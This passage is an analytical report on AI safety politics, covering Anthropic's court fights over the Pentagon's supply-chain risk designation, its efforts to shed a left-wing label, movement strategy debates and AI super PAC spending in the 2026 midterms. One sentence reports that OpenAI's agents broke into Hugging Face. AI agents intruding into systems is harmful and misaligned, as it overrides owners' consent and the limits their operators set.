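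Amodei thought Anthropic was penalised partly for its politics. In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which The Information later published, he wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping to its limits. The government cited the memo as further evidence of hostility. Lin gave the memo little weight because nothing suggested that officials knew of it when they made the designation. It is good evidence of what Amodei believed, but he was guessing at officials' motives on the day they banned his company.

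Still, the ruling matters for the AI safety movement. Much of the speech that Lin protected was about AI safety, including what Claude cannot yet do reliably and which limits the government should accept. Hegseth blamed "effective altruism" in the post that announced the punishment, and Trump called the company left-wing in his own post. Officials had made similar accusations against Anthropic since at least October 2025, but this time they accompanied an order that threatened the company with large losses. The record cannot show whether officials punished Anthropic because they believed the accusation or added it as an insult in a contract dispute.

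### The appeals court disagrees

Anthropic challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran.

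On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk as the 2018 law defines it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

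The two courts' decisions are partly compatible. The appeals court considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. It did not approve Trump's order to every agency or Hegseth's threat to contractors. Someone could reasonably think both that the military may reject a supplier it distrusts and that the president may not stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, which was Lin's example. But the courts conflict on motive. Both reviewed designations that Hegseth made on the same day, based largely on Michael's memo, and Lin saw unconstitutional retaliation while the majority in Washington did not.

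The judges' politics only partly explain this. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. Both had worked in his first administration, according to Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026). But a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who sided with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by mid-November. The Associated Press expected the government to challenge Lin's August ruling.

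The Pentagon has meanwhile stopped using Claude, the BBC reported on 5 October. The Pentagon told the BBC it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse data and find targets. Anthropic may not get this business back even if it wins every remaining appeal.

### Control or punishment?

The government's explanation deserves more credit than Lin gave it. Commanders need to know that a tool will work when they need it, and Michael said Anthropic told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Nobody would want to make that call during a missile attack. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, though Amodei assured the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

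Hegseth's ultimatum also supports the government's case. He threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he demanded that Anthropic accept the contract terms, not that it stop talking. Lin answered that the quarrel was already public by then. Amodei had written about surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay in January and discussed them with The New York Times on 12 February. Nobody at the Pentagon had called the company a risk before the dispute reached the press, although the two limits had been in force all along and Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for secret work. The dates fit either explanation, because Anthropic refused the terms and criticised them in the same few weeks.

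The size of the penalty is much harder to explain as a matter of control. A general who cannot accept Anthropic's limits has good reason to stop using Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, but that does not give the federal housing finance agency a reason to stop. Hegseth's two threats also contradict each other, since using the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Officials who really feared sabotage would hardly have kept negotiating, or worked with Anthropic on Mythos a few weeks later.

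Most likely, a real disagreement about control started the dispute, and anger at a supplier that publicly defied the Pentagon made the punishment so broad. Anthropic's politics probably made it easier for Trump to go that far, because few of his supporters would defend a company he had called radical left.

Some people on the right defended Anthropic in court. The libertarian Cato Institute joined four free-speech and technology groups in filing the *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), part of a free-market group, filed another. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI action plan, signed a brief with the Foundation for American Innovation, the right-of-centre think tank that once had AI safety funding. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in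 a personal capacity. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that a trade association for technology companies said it was concerned by the September ruling. These groups have different interests, but they could all worry that the government might do the same to someone else, whether or not they shared Anthropic's politics.

### How the government treated other AI companies

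OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has donated about as much to Democrats as Amodei has, so such donations did not disqualify a supplier. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given heavily to Trump's super PAC, which makes the company an imperfect comparison.

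Google is a better comparison. Its employees' donations to AI-related candidates are about as Democratic as those of Anthropic's staff, and the Pentagon chose its Gemini model as the first for GenAI.mil in December 2025. The Pentagon evidently accepted a left-leaning workforce in a company that did not fight over the terms.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in his memo as "safety theater". His dismissal suggests that OpenAI's limits were weaker than the ones the Pentagon refused from Anthropic, which fits the government's explanation. If the Pentagon had accepted the same limits from OpenAI, that would be strong evidence that control was only a pretext. No company with Republican leaders has publicly refused "all lawful uses", so the most useful comparison is not available.

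The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

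An inquiry that also covers OpenAI is weak evidence that the government is singling out Anthropic for its politics. Charges against Anthropic alone would be much stronger evidence, particularly since it was OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

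## How have AI safety groups tried to shed the Democratic label?

Anthropic has made the best-documented effort to shed the label. It published a rebuttal of the charges, played down its ties to effective altruism (EA), hired Republicans and presented safety rules as a way to stay ahead of China. It got many meetings in Washington, but officials kept calling it left-wing. The rest of the AI safety movement still disagrees about whether to stay neutral between the parties, side with the Democrats or build a mass movement against the AI companies.

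### Amodei's answer to the charges

Jack Clark, whose essay had started the October 2025 quarrel, quickly replied that David Sacks's attack was "perplexing" because Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared disclosure rules for AI to the labels on food and medicine.

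*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), dated 21 October, was more thorough. It answered five charges without naming Sacks.

| Charge | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is hostile to Trump | It offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, joined a White House pledge on health care, and opposed only one provision of Trump's budget bill |
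| It employs Democrats | It hires from both parties, as every major AI company does, and former Trump officials sit on its advisory council |
| Its rules would hurt startups | SB 53 exempts companies with under $500 million in revenue, Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption, and tens of thousands of startups are its customers |
| State laws would help China | Selling American chips to China would help it more, and Anthropic refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies |
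| Claude is "woke" | The conservative Manhattan Institute found Claude less biased than most rivals' models, and users in a Stanford study rated many other companies' models as more biased |

The answers on startups and bias are the strongest, because anyone can check them against the law and the two studies, although the Manhattan Institute had tested an older version of Claude. The answer on Trump is less complete. Amodei had also criticised the administration's policy on chip exports, as Nolan pointed out, and he did not mention having called Trump a "feudal warlord". He gave no figures for how many Republicans and Democrats the company employed, and said nothing about effective altruism or Democratic investors.

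Officials do not seem to have answered the statement directly. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met Trump officials and senators from both parties on 4 December 2025, and that a spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive". Twelve weeks later, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Sacks was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture in August 2026.

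404 Media thought Amodei was really trying to calm investors, who had watched Sacks, a White House adviser, attack the company for a week. If so, Sacks's opinion of the statement mattered less, but the statement still failed to change officials' minds.

### Playing down effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders were distancing themselves from EA months before Sacks's attack, probably more because of Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud than because of party politics. In a *Wired* article of March 2025, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member of the EA movement.

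A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, set these remarks against the company's history:

- Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th.
- He once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, at a time when he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy.
- Three of EA's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, were early investors.
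- Of the three trustees then overseeing the company, one ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, one had been managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and one ran a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and is married to Daniela Amodei, had joined Anthropic in January. The company did not announce it, Fortune (2025) reported.

Dario Amodei's denial is defensible, since a person can sign a pledge and later drift away, and EA has no membership list. His sister's remarks are much harder to defend, because her 2017 wedding page, quoted by a commenter on the post, described both her and her husband as "excited about effective altruism". An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though far less so than EA organisations. The employee added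 that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with EA, which the accusers rarely mention.

Daniela Amodei has since described her position better, comparing it to that of someone who shares parts of a political ideology without having a political affiliation. If she had said this at first, critics would have had less to use against her. As another commenter wrote, evasive answers about facts that anyone can look up tend to confirm the suspicion that there is something to hide. The denials also failed to persuade their intended audience. The memo that Curi and Caputo obtained in September 2026 still listed both Amodeis among the people who had built the EA network.

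### Hiring Republicans

Chris Liddell, who was appointed to Anthropic's board, is the most prominent Republican hire. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported the appointment on 13 February and noted that he had been chief financial officer of both Microsoft and General Motors and had helped to take GM public. A company preparing to go public would want someone with that experience whatever his politics. His time in Trump's first White House may also have appealed to Anthropic, but it gave the company no visible protection, as Trump's ban came two weeks later.

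Anthropic's lobbyists also come from both parties. One in-house lobbyist, Mary Croghan, was a senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee, and another, Rachel Appleton, worked in Biden's Justice Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic had by then paid nearly $1 million to two firms founded by Republicans and about $250,000 to one aligned with Democrats, and it had just hired a second Democratic firm. Fierce Government Relations has also registered to lobby for Anthropic, and Legis1, which covers Congress, describes the firm as a source of access to Republican leaders.

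In March 2026 Anthropic said it would triple its policy team and open a permanent Washington office (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, 2026). It spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much the spending on lobbyists achieved. The Washington Examiner gives them part of the credit for the defeat of the ban on state AI laws in 2025, though Marsha Blackburn and 17 Republican governors had their own reasons to oppose it. Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department in spring 2026, but by then Mythos had frightened those officials enough that they wanted to talk. The hires also did not stop Sacks from complaining that Anthropic kept liberal staff to "lobby for the old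 Biden AI agenda", a complaint that omitted the company's Republican hires.

There are fewer examples at nonprofits. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, helps lead the Public First network, which has a super PAC for each party. Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's programme is a senior fellow at Humans First, which also employs Alex McCoy as "Head of Left Coalition". Some safety donors have given to conservative groups instead of hiring conservatives themselves.

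The shortage was partly of staff. In May 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht observed in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that most staff at AI policy groups had recently moved from San Francisco and had little experience of party politics. They had few colleagues whom Republicans already knew and trusted, and a group cannot recruit such people in the month after an election.

### From safety to security, China and children

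Those groups could change their vocabulary quickly. Leicht noticed that most AI policy proposals had acquired "a stanza or two" on American leadership or beating China. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, for example, calls export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership". SB 53 rests on much the same idea of transparency, but Clark had defended it by talking about food labels. That December, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) presented safety researchers' goals under a title about competition, telling a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic builds "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI systems.

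Such language can be sincere. Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing Chinese-controlled customers, and many safety advocates do want chip controls. Leicht doesn't object in those cases, but he does object when groups attach "America First" to unrelated ideas, because political staff can see what they are doing. A group that officials had regarded as a somewhat neutral expert then looks like a clumsy political operator. Democrats may also come to see its proposals as Republican and reject them when they return to power.

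The borrowed arguments can also help the groups' opponents. When the Trump administration dropped Biden's chip export rule in May 2025, it cited the need to win the AI race. According to Leicht, AI policy groups had been contributing to that rhetoric for months, although most of them opposed the decision.

Another drawback of "security" is that it fits some dangers much better than others. Officials readily understand theft, hacking and hostile governments. A model that an American company builds in good faith and then cannot control is harder to describe as a security threat. Trump's June 2026 order provides only for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Mythos explains much of that emphasis, but advocates who had spent a year talking about foreign hackers were in a weak position to object to it.

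Child protection appeals to both parties, but it may do little to advance frontier safety. Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that someone who mainly cares about children or jobs has no good reason to support rules on catastrophic risk when a narrower law would deal with their concern. Utah's 2026 session is consistent with this argument. Doug Fiefia's combined bill stalled while the narrower chatbot bill passed the House, though White House pressure explains much of the difference.

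Talking about children doesn't make a group look less Democratic either. Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI in the November 2025 off-year elections, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. They attacked chatbots that give children dangerous advice, as an earlier generation had attacked tobacco companies.

### Should the movement stay neutral?

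*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, asks AI safety advocates to give up "hobby politics", meaning every public opinion that their main goal doesn't require. They would still have to argue about treaties and liability, but not about feminism or the Middle East. The essay compares advocates who mix causes to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth in 2035 but also keeps posting about zoning reform, which would make people start to doubt the warning. It recommends that organisations endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI safety, and that they recruit champions in both parties.

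Its main evidence is the politics of climate change. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent decades presenting the issue as left-wing, and activists helped them by taking up other left-wing causes. Sceptical Republicans concluded that supporting climate policy meant accepting those causes too.

Whether safety advocates are seen as neutral depends partly on their opponents. The essay admits that regulating companies and signing treaties sound left-wing however carefully an advocate behaves. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, calls safety advocates "perhaps the least left-aligned" of the technology right's adversaries, but Sacks still attacked them. Neutrality is also hard for people with strong politics of their own. *The current AI strategic landscape* expresses alarm that AI is becoming a left-right issue, but its left-wing writer has "zero interest in pretending" to be conservative.

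### Would an alliance with Democrats be better?

One reader of the asteroid essay thought the movement's aversion to the left had been a serious mistake, because left-wing activists would have taught AI safety researchers to distrust commercial motives, and fewer researchers would have gone to work for companies that are now racing each other. The essay's author replied that many on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work, which makes it hard for them to be allies in a campaign about the dangers of highly capable AI. Bernie Sanders doesn't think AI is a scam, but he may not be typical of the left.

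Leicht made a more practical case for the alliance in 2025. He suggested that groups whose ideas didn't suit Trump could help Democrats work out a technology policy, because the party needed one and would be more welcoming. That advice became more valuable when Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, because they will chair every committee from January. Laws can also last without support from both parties. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes and has survived repeated attempts at repeal.

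But Democrats held the presidency in 2010, and Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. A policy that only one party supports may also be short-lived, as Biden's AI order was, lasting less than 15 months. An alliance with Democrats would also make the accusation more accurate than it was when Sacks first made it.

### Elite access or mass opposition?

Other advocates think the choice between parties matters less than the number of people on their side. McCoy says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that good arguments alone will never outweigh the industry's money and political influence, so advocates need to join forces with organised constituencies. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white. McCoy expects crowds to turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and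 data centres, which he considers symptoms of the same unaccountable power that could produce a catastrophe. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, calls these subjects "side roads" to the destination.

A populist movement might also be hard to label, since it could include followers of both Bannon and Sanders. The founder of Sapiens First, a new group, writes in *A political movement will save us from extinction* that "ideological discomfort is essential for a broad coalition". How broad the coalition becomes depends on whom the organisers recruit. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to churches and unions, but also to No Kings, the protest movement against Trump. A coalition that starts with No Kings will have trouble attracting Trump's voters.

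*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, makes the fullest case against all this. Its author, Leicht, points out that useful safety rules change as the technology does. If a movement had formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, its demand would have been obsolete within a couple of years. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and adjust their demands, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Without such a measure, a movement is likely to drift toward whatever its members care about most, which will seldom be loss of control. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy's side draws the opposite conclusion from the same poll, that the cause will not succeed without allies.

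Leicht also feared that paying to organise the public would discredit the public's own opinions. He thinks senators dropped the ban on state AI laws because the opposition looked spontaneous. If safety donors had been funding it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf (fake grassroots activism). Two months after Leicht wrote this, Sacks was blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks didn't need a mass movement to make that charge, so avoiding one gives safety groups little protection, but funding one would give him better evidence.

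AI safety groups also risk being associated with extremists. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism did not produce the violence one might have expected. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with Sherman within weeks of hiring him, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

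According to research on environmental protest that Leicht cites, moderates can benefit from having radicals alongside them, provided the public can tell the two apart. AI safety groups would find it difficult to make that distinction clear, because those who lobby senators and those who march outside Anthropic's office may well have the same donors, and the administration has been watching their funding.

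## What did AI safety money do in the 2026 midterm elections?

AI safety groups backed candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterms, but they spent far more on Democrats. They spent the most, about $19 million, on Alex Bores in New York, who lost a Democratic primary in June. On 3 November, most of the Democrats they backed won and most of the Republicans they backed lost. Democrats did well across the country that night, so it is hard to tell what the money achieved.

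### Two networks with an arm in each party

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart set up Public First Action to help Democrats and Republicans separately. The group is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* lists three super PACs tied to the group. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First can support either. A donor who wants to help only one party can give to the super PAC that supports it.

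By June the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, about a quarter of it from Anthropic. Most of the other donors are unknown, so outsiders can't check whether they include big Democratic donors such as Dustin Moskovitz. Carson said the other donors include employees of OpenAI, Google and X, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

Anthropic had given $40 million by July on the condition that none of it go to elections. That condition matters less than it seems to, because a group that can pay for research and public education with Anthropic's money has more of its other money left for campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The Public First super PAC passed along another $3.3 million. Defending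 Our Values, the Republican arm, ended the quarter with about $315,000 in the bank.

Leading the Future has a similar structure. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, and it sent each $10 million in the second quarter. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

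The two networks disagree less about policy than one would expect from their spending. CNBC found that both want some safeguards, including protections for children online. Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI. Carson has fought attempts to override state laws, but he told CNBC that overriding them would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

### How much went to each party?

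By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the elections, according to Transformer's tracker, which Gage summarises. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, about 60% more than the $27.9 million from pro-industry groups, although Leading the Future had more money in reserve. Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, presumably because it counts some groups differently.

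*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), a Newsweek article, divides the spending up to late October by party. Its totals seem to leave out the Bores primary, because they show only $11 million in support from "AI-skeptic" groups for all candidates, and such groups spent more than that on Bores alone. The table adds that race, using the sums in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

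| Spending | On Democrats | On Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-industry groups, without the Bores race | $11 million | $18.5 million |
| Pro-industry groups, against Bores | $8 million | None |
| Pro-regulation groups, for Bores | $19 million | None |
| Pro-regulation groups, for other candidates ($11 million in all) | More than $1 million | More than $2.1 million |
| Pro-regulation groups, against candidates | Under $1 million | $9 million |

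The fourth row gives only minimums because Rouhandeh did not divide that $11 million by party. The Democratic minimum is the support for Valerie Foushee, a congresswoman from North Carolina. The Republican minimum is the combined support for three candidates: more than $1 million for Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, $857,426 for Scott Singer in Florida and $274,485 for Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska.

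Pro-regulation groups spent about $30 million supporting candidates, and at least $20 million (two thirds) went to Democrats. The true share is higher because that figure leaves out several other Democrats they helped. At least nine tenths of the money these groups spent attacking candidates was against Republicans. Outside the Bores race, 63% of pro-industry groups' spending went to Republicans.

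The pro-regulation rows add up to about $40 million, reasonably close to Transformer's later figure of $44.4 million. The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, may change the sums a little. More importantly, none of these figures includes what nonprofits such as Public First Action spent on their own issue advertising.

### Alex Bores loses in Manhattan

The Democratic primary on 23 June in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, effectively chose the district's next member of Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and the Public First network spent about $15 million for him. Allied groups brought his support to $19 million. Much of the difference probably came from two allies of the network that Gage names: You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, funded by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the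 trading firm Jane Street. Other outside groups also spent money, and the total passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He then promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

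By the time Leading the Future defeated Bores, it supported his RAISE Act in the weaker form that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed. It opposed him largely because he had wanted the stronger version. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were trying to show other politicians what to expect. He said Leading the Future wanted them to know that it would go after anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that it would support those who did.

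On that reading, the result was worse for Public First. Its allies spent more than twice as much as their opponents, and their best-known candidate still lost. But it is unclear whether the attacks caused his defeat. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so voters who cared about the issue had little reason to prefer either candidate because of it.

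### Are the groups that attacked Republicans part of the movement?

Transformer's tracker also counts two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, as "pro-safety". They probably paid for most of the $9 million in attacks on Republicans, since Gage describes punishing candidates as their main strategy and both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. AI-skeptic groups spent more against Husted than against any other candidate.

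Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It wants strong AI safety rules, but also workers' rights and an end to what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. A spokesperson said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage says this side of AI politics has Democratic Party donors among its backers and aims, among other things, to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

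Tomorrow Together is clearly a Democratic project, but it is hard to call it part of the AI safety movement. Gage puts both groups in a separate faction, the "AI Populists", who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Someone with that view might be satisfied if unions and elected officials controlled a powerful model, but a safety researcher would still worry about whether anyone could control it.

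Guardrails Alliance is harder to classify. It asks for safety regulation and takes money from AI workers, some of whom may well fear catastrophe. It also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, so it isn't simply working for the Democratic Party. It is reasonable to count it as an ally with a wider agenda, like the Institute for Family Studies on the right.

However, the movement has not separated itself from these groups. The Center for AI Safety, one of its main organisations, reported the midterms as a success for supporters of AI regulation and cited Tomorrow Together's six wins out of six as a "striking example" (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*). Critics who see this will understandably treat Tomorrow Together's donors and staff as evidence about the rest of the movement.

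### The general election

The table shows the general-election candidates of the Public First network whom Gage lists.

| Candidate | Party | Seat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California's 11th District | Won |
| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado's 8th | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio's 7th | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania's 7th | Won |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | Won |
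| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida's 25th | Lost |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas's 35th | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas's 9th | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama's 2nd | Lost |

Wiener's seat was safe for Democrats, but the other three Democrats took seats from Republicans. De La Cruz and Mealer lost in districts that Texas Republicans had redrawn in 2025 to favour their party, a sign of how bad the night was for Republicans.

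Leading the Future did no better in close races. Its biggest bet was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, spent $4.8 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used the industry's help against her, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Leading the Future also backed two Republicans who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. According to Stan, Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

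Florida's 25th District was the only race in which the two networks backed opposing candidates in November, and their choices were the opposite of what the accusation would predict. Defending Our Values, part of the network that critics call Democratic, spent $857,426 for Singer, the Republican. Think Big, part of the network funded by Andreessen and Brockman, spent $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent, who won by five points.

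All the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in November lost. Gage counts this as 11 wins out of 11, but Husted is on both groups' lists, so there were only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans and the other was Gomez, a Democrat. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but he was already vulnerable and had only narrowly beaten another Democrat in 2022.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

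Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so a group that opposed nine Republicans in competitive races could have expected most of them to lose even if it had spent nothing. For the same reason, the losses of the Republicans Public First supported don't show that its help was useless, since Singer, for example, might have lost by more without it.

Win rates are unreliable in ordinary years too, because backing a sure winner raises the rate without changing who gets elected, though it may earn the politician's gratitude. CNBC reported that by July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how such records come about, using the cryptocurrency network Fairshake as an example. Fairshake claimed a success rate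 of about 92%, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

AI groups have also taken credit for some races in which they were small spenders. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, but Brown won anyway. That is seven times what AI-skeptic groups had spent attacking Republicans nationwide by late October. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million opposing Ricketts's rival, about 50 times what Defending Our Values spent supporting Ricketts. It is hard to credit the AI groups with either result.

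A better test would compare candidates who got AI money with similar candidates who did not, for instance by how much each improved on their party's 2024 vote in the same district. Even then, the funded candidates might do better only because the groups chose strong candidates. There is also little to compare, since Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries.

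### Did voters care about AI?

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, a high share for an issue that hardly existed in 2024. But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more of them cited other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. CBS News (2026) concluded from its own exit polls that economic issues hurt Republicans. When NBC asked in October for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

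The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose mainly because they may raise electricity prices. Voters took the side opposed to data centres in at least 39 of 41 local ballot measures, but a local ban on data centres does not make AI models safer. In Texas, Ohio and Georgia, Democrats who had taken a hard line against data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)).

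CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted for their own party. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more likely to raise the issue.

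### A bipartisan plan with Democratic winners

Both sides of the argument can find evidence in the election. A Republican can fairly point out that at least two thirds of the money the pro-regulation groups spent supporting candidates went to Democrats, and that three of the Democrats Public First backed won seats held by Republicans. If the same donors continue this pattern for several elections, having a Republican arm will matter less and less.

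But the $19 million for Bores, more than two fifths of the pro-regulation side's spending, explains most of that imbalance. A group working for the Democratic Party would have put the money into the close races that decided control of Congress rather than a contest between Manhattan Democrats, and it would not have spent $857,426 trying to defeat Moskowitz.

The party of the winners is weak evidence of what the donors intended, because the donors chose candidates before they knew how the election would go. If Public First had backed the same candidates in a Republican wave, Singer, De La Cruz, Mealer and Marques would probably have won, and Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks would probably have lost. Nobody would then be citing its winners as evidence that it was a Democratic operation.

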